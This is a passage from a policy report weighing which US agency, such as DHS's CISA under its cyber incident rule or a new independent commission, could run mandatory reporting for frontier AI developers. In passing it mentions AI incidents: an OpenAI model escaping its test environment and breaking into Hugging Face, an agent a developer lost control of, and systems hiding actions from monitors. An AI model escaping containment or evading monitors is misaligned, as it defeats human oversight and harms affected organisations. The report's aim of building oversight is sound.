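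Enforcement is the department's weakest point. The Energy Information Administration gave up its cryptocurrency survey when two companies sued, and the national laboratories have no power to punish anyone. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would let the secretary impose large fines but would not provide an office with experience imposing them. If developers filed late for a year and the department neither issued a subpoena nor referred a case to the Justice Department, it would be treating them as research partners instead of regulating them.

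Some parts of the department are more exposed to political pressure than others. The EIA has better legal protection than any office in Commerce, though its losses since 2025 show how a government can weaken an agency without ordering it to do anything. NNSA and the laboratories answer to a secretary whose program depends on the AI companies' help. The final version of Form EIA-872 will be an early test of the EIA. If the EIA makes the survey voluntary after Abbey told a senator it would be compulsory, or delays it beyond 2027, Congress should not expect the agency to keep a register that cluster owners would rather not join.

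## The Department of Homeland Security and its cyber incident rule

Congress has already given the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) a reporting law that resembles several of the AI bills. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) requires the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to make hospitals, banks, power companies and many other organizations report serious cyberattacks within days. Its protections for their filings are more detailed than those in most of the AI bills. But almost five years after President Biden signed the law, no company has had to file a report under it.

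### How the reporting would work

The details below come from CISA's 2024 proposed rule, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements*. The final rule may be narrower.

An organization in a critical infrastructure sector would have to report if it exceeds the federal size limit for a small business in its industry. A smaller organization would have to report if it meets any of 16 other tests, which cover hospitals with at least 100 beds, water systems that serve more than 3,300 people, and school districts with at least 1,000 students. CISA counted 316,244 organizations in all, of which 310,855 are small by the federal definition, according to CRN's *CISA*.

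The largest AI developers would probably have to report too, even without a new AI law. Information technology is one of the sectors the rule covers, and a company in that sector that knowingly sells technology to the federal government would be covered whatever its size. A developer would then have to tell CISA if hackers stole a model's weights.

#### Deadlines and contents

A company would have 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it "reasonably believes" that one has occurred. If it paid a ransom, it would have to report the payment within 24 hours of making it, even if the attack was otherwise too minor to report. It would then have to send updates promptly until it told CISA that the incident was over.

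The proposal covers incidents that seriously compromise an organization's data or systems, endanger the safety of its operations or interrupt its business. It also covers break-ins that come through a cloud provider or another supplier. It excludes good-faith attacks made at the owner's request, such as security tests.

The duty to report falls on the organization whose systems suffer the incident. When an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, it would have been mainly Hugging Face that had to determine whether it had to file. OpenAI would have had to file only if the escape had also seriously affected its own systems. An AI incident law therefore needs to put the duty on the developer of the system that caused the damage, as the AI bills generally do.

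A report would describe the affected systems and their locations, when the incident began and when the company noticed it, what information the intruders reached, and which weaknesses they exploited. It would also cover the company's defenses, its response and anything that might identify the attackers. The company would hand over any copy it has of the malicious software. For a ransom payment, CISA would also ask for the amount, the payment instructions and whether the company got its data back.

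Companies need to provide only what they know at the time, which makes a 72-hour deadline realistic. They would also have to keep logs, messages from the attackers and forensic records for at least two years after their latest report. An AI law could adopt this requirement almost unchanged. Investigators would need an AI agent's logs to work out why it left its test environment, and a company short of storage might otherwise delete them within weeks.

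#### Shields for the filings

CIRCIA exempts reports from the Freedom of Information Act and from similar state and local laws. A company can mark material as proprietary, and it keeps its trade secret protection and legal privileges when it files. Nobody can sue it for submitting a report. Courts cannot admit the report or any draft written solely to prepare it as evidence, but a plaintiff can still demand the underlying logs.

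CIRCIA also bars federal, state and local agencies from using information they got solely from a company's report to regulate that company or take enforcement action against it. A regulator that learns the same fact from another source, such as a customer or a newspaper, can use it. The law makes exceptions for regulators that accept a report to CISA in place of one filed with them, and for agencies writing general cybersecurity rules. Agencies may also use reports to respond to a specific threat of death or serious harm, and to prosecute the crimes that companies report.

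This bargain suits a company that has been hacked, because the government mainly wants to warn others and catch the attacker. It is a much worse fit for a developer whose own model caused the harm. If Congress copied the clause into an AI law, a developer could report that it had ignored its own safety rules, and no agency could penalize it based on that report. The House bill to make CAISI permanent has a similar problem, although its restrictions apply to information from tests.

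#### From a request to a courtroom

If CISA has reason to believe that a company failed to report, the director can send the company a request for information. News stories and intelligence from other agencies are sufficient grounds. The company cannot appeal the request. If it does not answer adequately, the director may issue a subpoena after at least 72 hours, and cannot delegate that decision. If the company disobeys the subpoena, the director can ask the Attorney General to sue, and a judge can punish continued refusal as contempt of court. State and local governments are exempt from the requests and subpoenas.

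If CISA read about an unreported breach on a Monday and delivered its request that day, it could issue a subpoena no earlier than Thursday, and the company would have until the following Thursday to ask the director to withdraw it. The proposal sets no deadline for the director's decision or for the lawsuit, so a determined company could probably delay complying for months.

CIRCIA's penalties are mostly indirect, and it sets no daily fine for failing to report. If a case may justify barring a company from government contracts, the director must refer it to the official who can do so. Anyone who knowingly lies in a report can go to prison under the general law on false statements. A company that waits for a subpoena also loses the legal protections that come with reporting, and the director may pass the information it hands over to prosecutors or regulators.

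That last provision is the most useful one for an AI law. A developer would have a strong reason to report a bad incident on its own initiative, because the same facts would be much more dangerous to it if CISA had to compel their disclosure. The incentive would work only if CISA occasionally issued subpoenas.

### What it would cost

CISA expected 210,525 reports between 2023 and 2033. It estimated the total cost at $2.6 billion, with industry paying $1.4 billion and the government $1.2 billion. The government's share is about $5,700 a report, including computer systems and analysis. By the earlier estimate, an AI reporting office would spend about $10 million a year on 320 filings, or roughly $31,000 each. Most cyber reports need to be sorted and compared with others, while an expert needs to read a developer's answers closely.

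Industry's largest cost under CIRCIA is working out what the rule requires, because so many organizations would have to check whether it applies to them. An AI law that covered 25 companies would avoid most of that cost.

In *CIRCIA*, Congressional Research Service analyst Chris Jaikaran (2024) suggested that Congress might want to examine whether CISA can turn the reports into useful intelligence. If it cannot, companies will have spent over a billion dollars on reports that are stored but not used.

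### No final rule in December 2026

Congress gave CISA two years to propose a rule and 18 months after that to finish it. CISA asked for early comments and held listening sessions, then published the proposal on April 4, 2024, about three weeks late. The final rule was due in October 2025, but in August of that year Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Agency Pushes Data Breach Reporting Final Rule to 2026* (2025) reported that the administration had moved the date to May 2026.

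CISA then scheduled town halls between March 9 and April 2, 2026, to hear from companies again. It postponed them because the department's funding had lapsed, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026). The funding dispute was about immigration enforcement. The town halls took place in June, and the target moved to September. Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026), in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, thought the discussions offered clues to how the agency might settle the main disputes.

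CISA sent a final rule to the White House budget office on October 1, 2026. It was still under review on November 11, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). McDermott Will & Schulte's *2027 Privacy And Data Security Horizon Scan* (2026), dated December 1, forecasts publication around the turn of the year and says the rule will probably take effect at least 60 days later. As of December 2026, the rule is not yet public or in force. The first compulsory reports are unlikely before March 2027, five years after the law was enacted.

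Some of this delay came from the size of the task. Commenters wanted CISA to cover fewer organizations, ask for less information and fit its rule to the more than three dozen existing federal cyber reporting requirements. A rule for a few AI developers would meet less of this resistance, but its opponents would be richer. Events like the funding lapse and the change of administration could delay any rule, so an AI law that chose DHS should say what happens if the department misses its deadline. Congress could put a basic form in the statute and make the reporting duty take effect on a fixed date, then let CISA add details later.

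Meanwhile CISA relies mainly on voluntary reports. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* covers a new form, released on November 9, that asks companies to describe attacks in the terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalog of hackers' methods. If two companies use the same terms for the same technique, analysts can see that one group may have attacked both. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, keeps a similar catalog of attacks on AI systems. An AI incident form would also need standard terms for what the systems themselves do wrong, such as hiding their actions from a monitor.

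CISA already receives some reports under requirements that another agency enforces. Since 2021 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), also part of DHS, has ordered operators of major pipelines to report cyber incidents to CISA. TSA can fine companies that disobey, and CISA analyzes the reports.

### What would carry over to AI

CISA could adapt its incident-reporting channel to AI fairly quickly. It has a web portal, staff who answer calls from companies in trouble, and a proposed form that allows for incomplete first reports. The rule would also let a law firm or a security company file on a client's behalf, which helps when the client's systems are down.

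CIRCIA's sharing arrangements are also worth copying. Federal agencies that receive cyber incident reports must pass them to CISA within 24 hours. CISA can also sign an agreement with another agency so that companies only have to report to that agency, if the contents and deadlines of the reports are similar. It must publish these agreements and can end them at any time. Two of the pending House bills would require a developer to report the same incident to Commerce and Homeland Security on different schedules. A similar arrangement would let the developer report once.

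Training-run reports are much harder to fit into the system, as the table shows.

| | CIRCIA report | Training-run report |
|---|---|---|
| What it describes | An attack that has already happened | A plan, or a run still under way |
| The company's position | Usually the victim | The possible source of the danger |
| Who may have to file | About 316,000 organizations | Perhaps 25 companies |
| What officials do with it | Warn others and look for patterns | Question one developer about its plans |
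| How officials notice a missing report | Victims, news stories, intelligence | Chip sales, electricity use, employees |

CISA's methods depend on having many reports. One hospital's report of a strange login means little, but 20 similar reports in a week reveal a campaign. CISA can then warn other hospitals without naming the first victims. Frontier AI has too few developers for this. If CISA warned the industry that a developer with more than 100,000 chips had lost control of an agent, everyone in the field would soon work out which one it was. Developers would want a say over such warnings, which would then take longer to issue.

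An unreported training run is also harder to detect than an unreported cyber incident. Ransomware can close an emergency room and draw press coverage, but an undisclosed training run causes no such disruption. CISA would therefore need chip and electricity records, which Commerce and Energy are better placed to collect. Its staff would also have to review plans for work that has not gone wrong and may never do so, though most of their experience is with emergencies.

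### Fewer people, and a little more money

CISA had about 3,400 employees when President Trump returned to office in January 2025 and about 2,400 by that December. Many took resignation or early retirement offers, and the department reassigned others to immigration enforcement. For fiscal 2026 the administration proposed cutting the agency's budget by nearly $500 million, but Congress made a smaller cut.

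Senate appropriators want to start rebuilding CISA. Their fiscal 2027 proposal, released on November 12, would give the agency about $2.68 billion, $77 million more than in 2026, MeriTalk reported. It includes more than $60 million to fill critical jobs and calls for at least one dedicated cybersecurity adviser in every state and territory. If each new employee cost the $308,000 that BIS budgets for a technical specialist, $60 million would pay for about 195 people, or a fifth of those who left. The proposal also includes at least $5 million for automated security testing with AI tools, which would help civilian agencies defend themselves.

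Those new employees would have plenty of work even without AI filings. CIRCIA's reports will probably start arriving in 2027, and CISA also handles cases for Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws that AI tools find. A 33-person AI office would be little more than 1 percent of CISA's present staff, but a manager short of analysts during a wave of ransomware attacks would be tempted to borrow people from it.

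### Four bills in November

House Republicans introduced four bills in November 2026 to help the department deal with cyber threats from AI, ExecutiveGov reported. Two are directly relevant to whether CISA could run a reporting regime.

Representative Vince Fong's BRIDGE AI Act would create a pilot program at CISA to bring in AI specialists from national laboratories, universities, federally funded research centers and private companies. This is a sensible way, and perhaps the only quick way, to get expertise the agency lacks. But CISA would have to keep anyone on loan from a developer away from competitors' reports, and a pilot would not give an office permanent staff.

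The ROOT CAUSE Act, from Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA. The board would find out what caused major incidents, including attacks linked to AI, and recommend ways to prevent them. A majority of its members would have to vote to open an investigation. It could not regulate or punish anyone, and nobody would face civil or criminal liability because of its findings.

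DHS has had a board like this before. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which Biden created by executive order, concluded in a 2024 report that a series of avoidable mistakes by Microsoft had allowed a Chinese break-in at the company. The board had no subpoena power, so it depended on companies to cooperate. In January 2025 the department dismissed all its members while they were investigating another Chinese operation, against American telephone companies. Luttrell's bill would establish the new board by statute, making it harder to abolish, although a president could still leave seats empty.

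A board that investigates accidents would complement an AI incident law well. Companies might speak more freely to investigators who cannot fine them, much as they do to CAISI's testers. The board could not replace an agency that receives reports, because it would investigate only a few large cases, after they happened.

The other two bills matter less here. Matt Van Epps's AI INSIGHT Act would have CISA help civilian agencies monitor AI agents on their networks, limit the agents' access and shut them off. CISA's staff would learn from daily use how agents misbehave, which would help them interpret developers' incident reports. Andy Ogles's SECURE IT Act would write into law the department's role as lead agency for the information technology sector, which includes AI developers.

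### The chemical program that expired

DHS used to run a mandatory reporting program, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, which Congress allowed to expire. It began in 2007, out of concern that terrorists might steal dangerous chemicals or attack the plants that hold them. Sites with more than a set amount of any of about 300 chemicals had to report them online. The department ranked the riskiest sites, which then had to submit security plans and admit inspectors.

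More than four years after the program's first rules, the department had not approved a single security plan. In 2013 GAO estimated that clearing the backlog could take another seven to nine years, but officials simplified the process and finished much sooner. By 2023 the program covered about 3,200 high-risk sites, and CISA was checking around 300 names a day against the government's terrorist watchlist to help companies screen people seeking access.

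The program's legal authority was temporary, and Congress had extended it several times. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it again, and the chemical industry's main trade group supported the extension. The Senate tried to pass the extension by unanimous consent, which a single member can block, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. The authority expired on July 28, 2023.

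CISA could no longer inspect sites, enforce security plans or require companies to declare chemicals, and it stopped checking names. It offered voluntary advice instead. Members of Congress introduced bills to revive the program, but more than two years later none had become law. One of the 16 tests in CISA's April 2024 CIRCIA proposal still covered any chemical site subject to the expired standards.

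In January 2024, hackers broke into the online system where CISA still kept the chemical companies' filings, through a flaw in remote access equipment made by Ivanti. Only days earlier, CISA had ordered other federal agencies to protect themselves against flaws in Ivanti equipment. In June, it told the companies that it had found no evidence that the hackers took anything, but that they might have seen the companies' security plans and vulnerability assessments.

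An AI law could repeat each part of this history. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would end its testing program after seven years, and the House bill on CAISI would end the center's authority after five. Expiry dates serve a reasonable aim, making lawmakers reconsider a program that may not be working, but a lapse would end the duty to report while leaving the government with years of filings on developers' training methods. Congress could keep the duty in force until it votes to end it, and require the agency to destroy or return the filings within a fixed time if the program closes.

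### Homeland Security against the four criteria

CISA's technical expertise is in computer security. Its analysts could judge how well a developer protects its model weights, which was one of the four topics in the 2024 BIS proposal, and could recognize an AI agent's break-in from the traces it leaves. They have little experience with training plans or tests of biological knowledge. CISA would be failing if it gave a developer that had lost control of a model the same advice it gives any hacked company, such as changing passwords and updating software.

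The department has a mixed record on protecting secrets. CISA works with the NSA and the FBI on classified threats, so it has cleared staff and secure rooms, and CIRCIA would give it the best legal protections of any system examined here. The 2024 break-in showed that legal protections do not stop hackers. In January 2026 Politico reported that the agency's acting director had uploaded unclassified government documents marked for official use only to the public version of ChatGPT. The agency said he had permission for limited use. Congress should still want filings kept on a separate network, with a log of who opens them that the department's inspector general can read.

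Enforcement is CISA's weakest point. The agency usually helps companies that have been attacked, and it needs them to keep asking for help. In 2021, Congress gave it a separate subpoena power to identify the owners of vulnerable equipment so that it could warn them. The CISA proposal continues this approach, with a request before every subpoena and no fine. Bigger fines, as in the AI Kill Switch Act, would give the director a penalty that nobody at the agency is used to threatening. Elsewhere in DHS, the Coast Guard and the Transportation Security Administration have people with more experience of inspections and penalties. If several developers missed the 72-hour deadline in a year and the director signed no subpoena, the shields would be protecting companies that had not earned them.

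CISA is severely exposed to political pressure. Trump fired its first director, Chris Krebs, in November 2020 after Krebs said that the election had been secure, and in April 2025 he ordered an investigation of Krebs. Since then CISA has lost almost a third of its staff, and a dispute over immigration enforcement has delayed its most important rule. The department's budget fights might weaken AI reporting even if no company attacked it directly. Separate funding that continues during a lapse in appropriations would help, as would a rule that DHS cannot lend AI reporting staff to other duties.

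The first months of CIRCIA will be a fair test of how well CISA handles urgent reports. The best measure will be the time between the first report of a new kind of attack and CISA's warning to other organizations. If CISA usually issues warnings within a few days, it has an incident channel that AI developers could use. A 72-hour reporting deadline for developers would achieve very little if the warnings take weeks.

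## A new independent AI agency

All five candidates examined so far answer to a cabinet secretary. The remaining option is a commission outside the departments, so that no secretary could bury a report or spare a favored company. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will, and its reasoning covers almost any commission that enforces a law. Congress can still create an AI commission, but it would have less protection from the president than supporters intended when they proposed one in 2023. It would also start with no staff, files or secure rooms.

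### What independence used to mean

The FTC, which enforces competition and consumer protection law, is the usual model. According to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, it has five members who serve staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three may come from the same party. The president nominates them and the Senate confirms them. By law, the president could dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

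With five seats and seven-year terms, about three seats come open during a four-year presidency, so a new president could usually win a majority, but not at once. The party limit left room for members who could object in public, and the limit on dismissal kept the president from firing them for it. The Supreme Court upheld the limit on dismissal in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), after President Roosevelt fired a commissioner over policy. Congress copied the design for dozens of agencies.

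### Trump v. Slaughter

In March 2025 President Trump fired both Democrats on the FTC, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He gave no cause, telling them only that their service did not fit his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, but on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

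Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to dismiss anyone who uses it on his behalf. He pointed to the FTC's powers to make binding rules, decide cases against companies in its own hearings, and sue in federal court. An AI agency that could update a compute threshold or fine a developer for a missing report would have at least one of these powers.

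Roberts also argued that when one elected person is in charge, voters know whom to blame. This argument has some force for AI reporting, since anyone angry about the June order that led Anthropic to shut off two models knew which administration had issued it. It is weaker for favors done in private, such as dropping an inquiry, because voters cannot punish what they never hear about. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that Congress had been creating agencies of this kind since 1887 and that the ruling unsettled more than a century of practice.

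According to a footnote in the majority opinion, when the Court has struck down a limit on dismissal, it has usually removed only that clause and left the agency standing. If Congress gave an AI commission strong powers and protected its members from dismissal, a court would probably remove the protection and leave the powers. Justice Neil Gorsuch noted in a concurring opinion that a president would probably veto a bill to take such powers back. Congress could avoid this problem by writing the consequence into the original law, for instance that the power to fine passes to a court if the protection is struck down.

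#### A possible exception

Roberts left some questions open. The same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld removal protection for Federal Reserve governors because of the Fed's distinct history, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). A new AI agency would not have a similar history.

Roberts contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", a phrase from *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976). In that case, the Court held that the Federal Election Commission, whose members were chosen partly by Congress, could collect and publish the financial reports that campaigns must file but could not make rules or bring lawsuits. The members of a commission that only received AI reports, studied them and informed Congress might therefore still be protected from removal.

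Relying on this exception would be risky. The majority also wrote that an agency uses executive power when it "executes" a law against private parties, and requiring a developer to answer questions or face a penalty looks very much like that. Even if the exception held, another agency, controlled by the president, would have to write the rules and punish violators.

### The February 2025 order

Trump had already reduced the commissions' independence by other means. Before 2025, independent agencies did not have to submit draft rules for White House review. Executive Order 14215, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (2025), now requires them to send every significant rule to the White House budget office before publishing it. An AI commission that wanted to change its reporting threshold would have to wait for the same review as Commerce.

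Beyond rules, the order has the budget office set performance standards for the heads of these agencies and lets it stop an agency from spending its appropriation on a particular activity, as far as the law allows. Each agency must have a politically appointed White House liaison and clear its strategic plan with the budget office. Legal opinions from the president and the attorney general bind every employee. If the attorney general decided that a cluster spread over three buildings was three clusters, the commission's lawyers could not argue otherwise in court without permission.

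A later president could revoke the order, and Congress could exempt an AI commission from parts of it. But since *Slaughter*, a president who wanted to see a draft rule could dismiss the commissioners who refused to send it.

### What Congress can still build

The table shows what has happened to each feature of the old design.

| Feature | Legal position after *Slaughter* | What it would protect |
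|---|---|---|
| Dismissal only for cause | Probably void for any body that makes rules, decides cases or sues | Nothing, unless the exception for investigative bodies holds |
| Fixed, staggered terms | Allowed, but the president can end a term early | Slows turnover under presidents who let members finish |
| Party limit | Not at issue in the case | Caps one party's seats but does not fill the others |
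| Several members who vote | Allowed | Makes it harder for one official to drop a case quietly |
| Minimum number of members, or more than a bare majority, to act | Probably allowed | Gives the minority or the Senate a brake, at the cost of delay |
| Expert career staff | Job protection uncertain for some | Keeps knowledge in place when commissioners leave |
| Separate budget | Allowed | Protects against shutdowns, but not against the agency's own head |
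| Direct reports to Congress | Allowed | Makes interference easier to see |

A separate budget gives an agency less protection than it appears to. Congress funds the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which polices lenders, from the Federal Reserve's earnings instead of annual appropriations. In February 2025 the bureau's acting head, who was also the White House budget director, announced that it would not draw its next installment of funding. That July, Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw from 12 to 6.5 percent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses. The arrangement had protected the bureau from hostile appropriators for more than a decade, but it did little once the president had chosen an acting head who wanted a smaller bureau.

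The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum, or more than a bare majority for decisions. If a five-member commission could have at most three members from one party and needed four votes to close an investigation, the majority party could not close one alone. But if every action required four votes, a president could stop the commission from acting by leaving the other party's seats empty. Congress could require four votes only for decisions that favor a company, such as dropping a case or granting an exemption, and a simple majority to open an investigation.

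#### Commissions that lost their members

According to the Congressional Research Service, Trump has dismissed dozens of commissioners since January 2025. Members of at least eight agencies have sued. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) mentions firings at the agencies that handle job discrimination, workplace abuse and product safety. In June 2025, Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

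How much of an agency's work stopped depended on its quorum rule. The FTC had only two commissioners left, both Republicans (National Law Review, *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor*, 2026), but it kept operating because its quorum is a majority of sitting members. The National Labor Relations Board needs three members, and a firing in January 2025 left it with two. Apart from a few weeks when a court order restored the dismissed member, it could not decide appeals until the Senate confirmed new members that December. Its regional offices still investigated complaints and held union elections.

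The Federal Election Commission (FEC) is the best guide to how an AI commission might fail. It needs four members to act. Trump fired one early in 2025, another left, and on May 1 it lost its quorum, which it did not regain that year. Campaigns still filed their reports and the staff still published them, but the commission could not open an investigation, approve a fine or give a campaign formal advice on the law. An AI commission without a quorum would keep collecting notices of training runs, but developers would learn that it could not punish them for filing false ones.

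A quorum rule can also restrain a president's own appointees. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission lost its quorum in January 2025. Its Republican chair had criticized the agency's guidance on workplace harassment but could not repeal it until a new member arrived in October.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews surveillance programs, also resembles an AI reporting agency because its staff work with classified material. Trump dismissed three of its members in January 2025, leaving one. The board could not open new reviews in its own name, though its staff continued some existing work. The board only investigates and advises, so it is close to the kind of body Roberts may have left room for, but Congress had never limited dismissals in its statute.

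An AI reporting law could reduce the damage by authorizing a career staff director to accept filings, ask follow-up questions and issue subpoenas when the commission has no quorum. Only rules and penalties would then have to wait for a quorum.

### Who has proposed an AI commission

The idea became prominent at a Senate hearing in May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested a new agency to license the most capable models. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed and wanted existing agencies to regulate particular uses of AI. Senator Richard Blumenthal warned that companies would outmaneuver a new agency unless it had scientific expertise as well as money.

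That September he and Senator Josh Hawley published a framework for an "independent oversight body" that would license developers of advanced general-purpose models, audit them and work with state attorneys general. Strict conflict-of-interest rules were meant to limit staff moves between the body and the companies. The one-page framework did not specify how many members the body would have or how the president could remove them. The senators' 2025 bill gave testing to the Energy Department instead, a choice Biometric Update expected industry and civil liberties advocates to question.

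Senator Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, proposed a broader body. His Digital Platform Commission Act, which he introduced in 2022 and again in 2023 with Peter Welch of Vermont, would create a commission of five Senate-confirmed members to regulate online platforms. A council of 18 technologists and other experts would propose technical standards. Bennet compared the commission to the expert agencies Congress created for medicines and broadcasting, and argued that the Justice Department and the FTC lacked the tools to regulate platforms. The 2023 version also covered companies whose content comes mainly from algorithms, which would include chatbot providers. But the bill concerns services that the public uses, so a developer training a model for its own use might never have to report to the commission.

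#### Proposals since September 2026

After a departing Anthropic researcher warned that AI could cause human extinction, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called for a federal agency "like we have for nuclear power and airplanes" (Khanna, 2026). Those two industries have different kinds of regulators, since a five-member commission oversees nuclear power, while the Federal Aviation Administration has a single head and belongs to the Transportation Department. Later that month Khanna announced the Human Control Over AI Act, a bill that would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*). Under the bill, independent auditors would work inside every frontier developer and report directly to the new agency, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*.

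Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to create a cabinet department. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence and create Department* (2026) describes a bill that would permanently ban systems that exceed human cognitive ability, pause the most advanced development and require federal approval before deployment. It covers models trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual threshold. Because its secretary would sit in the president's cabinet, the department would be no more independent than Commerce.

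*A Federal AI Authority*, a plan by Massachusetts congressional candidate Jason Poulos, offers the most direct answer to the problem of dismissal. It would create a commission with the traditional protections against dismissal and exempt its rules from White House review. If the courts did not allow those protections, the authority would rely on its own funding, staggered terms, binding standards for its decisions and a parallel set of state regulators. The state regulators would be the most useful of these because the president cannot dismiss them.

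House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, has objected that Congress is less qualified than the companies to understand AI. That is a reason for Congress not to write technical rules itself, and it is also the usual reason lawmakers create expert agencies. Trump has said that the companies will police one another, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that he has resisted anything that might slow the industry. If Congress passed the bill before January 2029, Trump would have to nominate the commission's first members, and he could keep it from operating by leaving the seats empty.

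### How long a new agency takes to start

Three earlier agencies started at very different speeds, mainly because of what they inherited.

| Agency | Law signed | Opened | What it inherited | First rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | October 11, 1974 | January 19, 1975 | About 2,000 staff and a full set of rules from the Atomic Energy Commission | In force on the first day |
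| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | July 21, 2010 | July 21, 2011 | Some staff and many existing rules from seven agencies | First major new rule issued in January 2012, in force in October 2013 |
| Chemical Safety Board | November 15, 1990 | January 1998 | Nothing | Accident reporting rule in February 2020 |

The NRC opened 100 days after President Ford signed the law creating it, because Congress formed it by splitting an existing agency to separate the regulators of nuclear power from its promoters. No federal office today could give an AI commission a similar start. Congress could transfer CAISI's testers and a few people from BIS, but the commission would begin with dozens of staff and no reporting rules in force.

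The CFPB is a fairer comparison. It had 757 employees at the end of 2011. It issued its first major new rule, on money that people send abroad, 18 months after the law that created it. The Federal Reserve had already published a draft of that rule, which gave the bureau a head start. The rule took effect 39 months after the law. The bureau announced its first enforcement action, against Capital One, in July 2012, two years after the law.

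A small new agency may not start work for years. A 1990 law created the Chemical Safety Board to investigate industrial accidents, but the board went without funding for seven years. The law also told it to write a rule requiring companies to report accidental chemical releases. For two decades after it opened, the board relied on other agencies and the news to learn of accidents, and it issued the rule only after a federal judge ordered it to in 2019. An AI commission with 30 people and urgent cases could just as easily put off its reporting rule if nobody sued.

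At the CFPB's pace, a commission created in July 2027 would issue its first new rule in January 2029, the month Trump leaves office. The Sanders–Casar bill would cover this delay by stopping development until the department is fully staffed and has issued its rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Developers would then have a strong reason to want the department running quickly. But a president or a Senate minority that wanted to prolong the pause could hold up nominees, and companies would sue over what "fully staffed" means.

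A separate agency would also cost more. The earlier estimate of a 33-person reporting office assumed that a larger department would handle personnel, purchasing and most other administration. If the new agency has five commissioners with three aides each, plus 12 people for budgets, hiring, contracts and an inspector general, the total rises to 65. At $308,000 a person, the annual cost doubles from $10 million to $20 million. That is small compared with the companies' spending, but about half the staff would do work other than reviewing filings.

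### Borrowing a home

Setting up secure rooms and obtaining clearances would take longer than anything except writing the rules. Security officials must inspect and approve a room before anyone can store classified papers there. Vetting for a Top Secret clearance took about eight months on average in early 2025. A commission could save time by hiring people who already have clearances, but its most important recruits would come from AI companies and universities, where few people have them.

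Congress could let an existing department run the agency until it is ready, as it did with the CFPB. In 2010 Congress put the Treasury Secretary in charge until the bureau had a Senate-confirmed director. The Treasury helped hire staff and set up offices, but inspectors general advised that the secretary could use the powers the bureau had inherited but not its new powers over companies such as payday lenders. In May 2011, 44 Republican senators said they would not confirm any director until Congress replaced the post with a commission. President Obama appointed Richard Cordray during a disputed Senate recess in January 2012, and the Senate did not confirm him until July 2013.

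An AI law should give the interim host every power the commission will have, from the first day. BIS could start receiving reports soonest, because its staff have already drafted the questions and run a secure portal for chemical declarations. The Energy Department would be a better host for anything classified. In either case, the host's secretary should have no right to read the filings, and the files should be kept in a separate system that can move with the commission.

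The law would also need an end date for the host agency's role that a president cannot evade. If the host kept the reports until three commissioners took office, a president who preferred the host could keep them there by declining to nominate anyone. Congress could instead transfer the reports and staff on a fixed date, such as 24 months after enactment, and let the career staff director run the new agency until it has a quorum.

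### How a commission measures up

A new commission would start with no technical capacity. In the long run it could build more than an office in Commerce could, because Congress could let it pay above the normal federal scale, as it has done for several financial regulators. Running the reporting program would also be its only job, so nobody could reassign its analysts to export licenses or ransomware. If it still relied on its host agency's engineers two years after opening to read training plans, it would not be building that capacity.

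A new agency ranks last of the six candidates on security clearance infrastructure. Borrowing another agency's facilities solves the immediate problem, but later moving an archive of training methods to a new building creates another chance for a leak. It would be a bad sign if commissioners voted on penalties without the clearances to read the evidence.

A new agency would have no enforcement record, but it could develop a strong enforcement culture. The FTC won a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon in September 2025, ten times the penalty BIS imposed on Applied Materials, though only about 0.4 percent of Amazon's annual revenue. The FTC filed the case in 2023 and finished it after losing its Democratic commissioners. So a commission can pursue a large technology company even when the president controls every seat, at least when he does not object. An AI commission would have failed to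 develop a strong enforcement culture if it went two years without opening a case, or opened cases only against companies out of favor at the White House.

The main reason to want a commission is to protect decisions from political pressure, and *Slaughter* has made that reason much weaker. The president could dismiss the members, review their rules and limit their spending. Still, the members would not answer to a secretary with a duty to promote the industry, as the Office of AI Security that Representative Trahan has proposed for Commerce would. A president who wanted to protect a developer might have to fire several people in public and then find replacements the Senate would accept. Congress could strengthen that safeguard by requiring the commission to publish its vote and any dissents each time it closes a case, with trade secrets and classified information removed. But nobody would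 be left to dissent if the seats reserved for the other party stayed empty.

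## Promoting and regulating an industry in one agency

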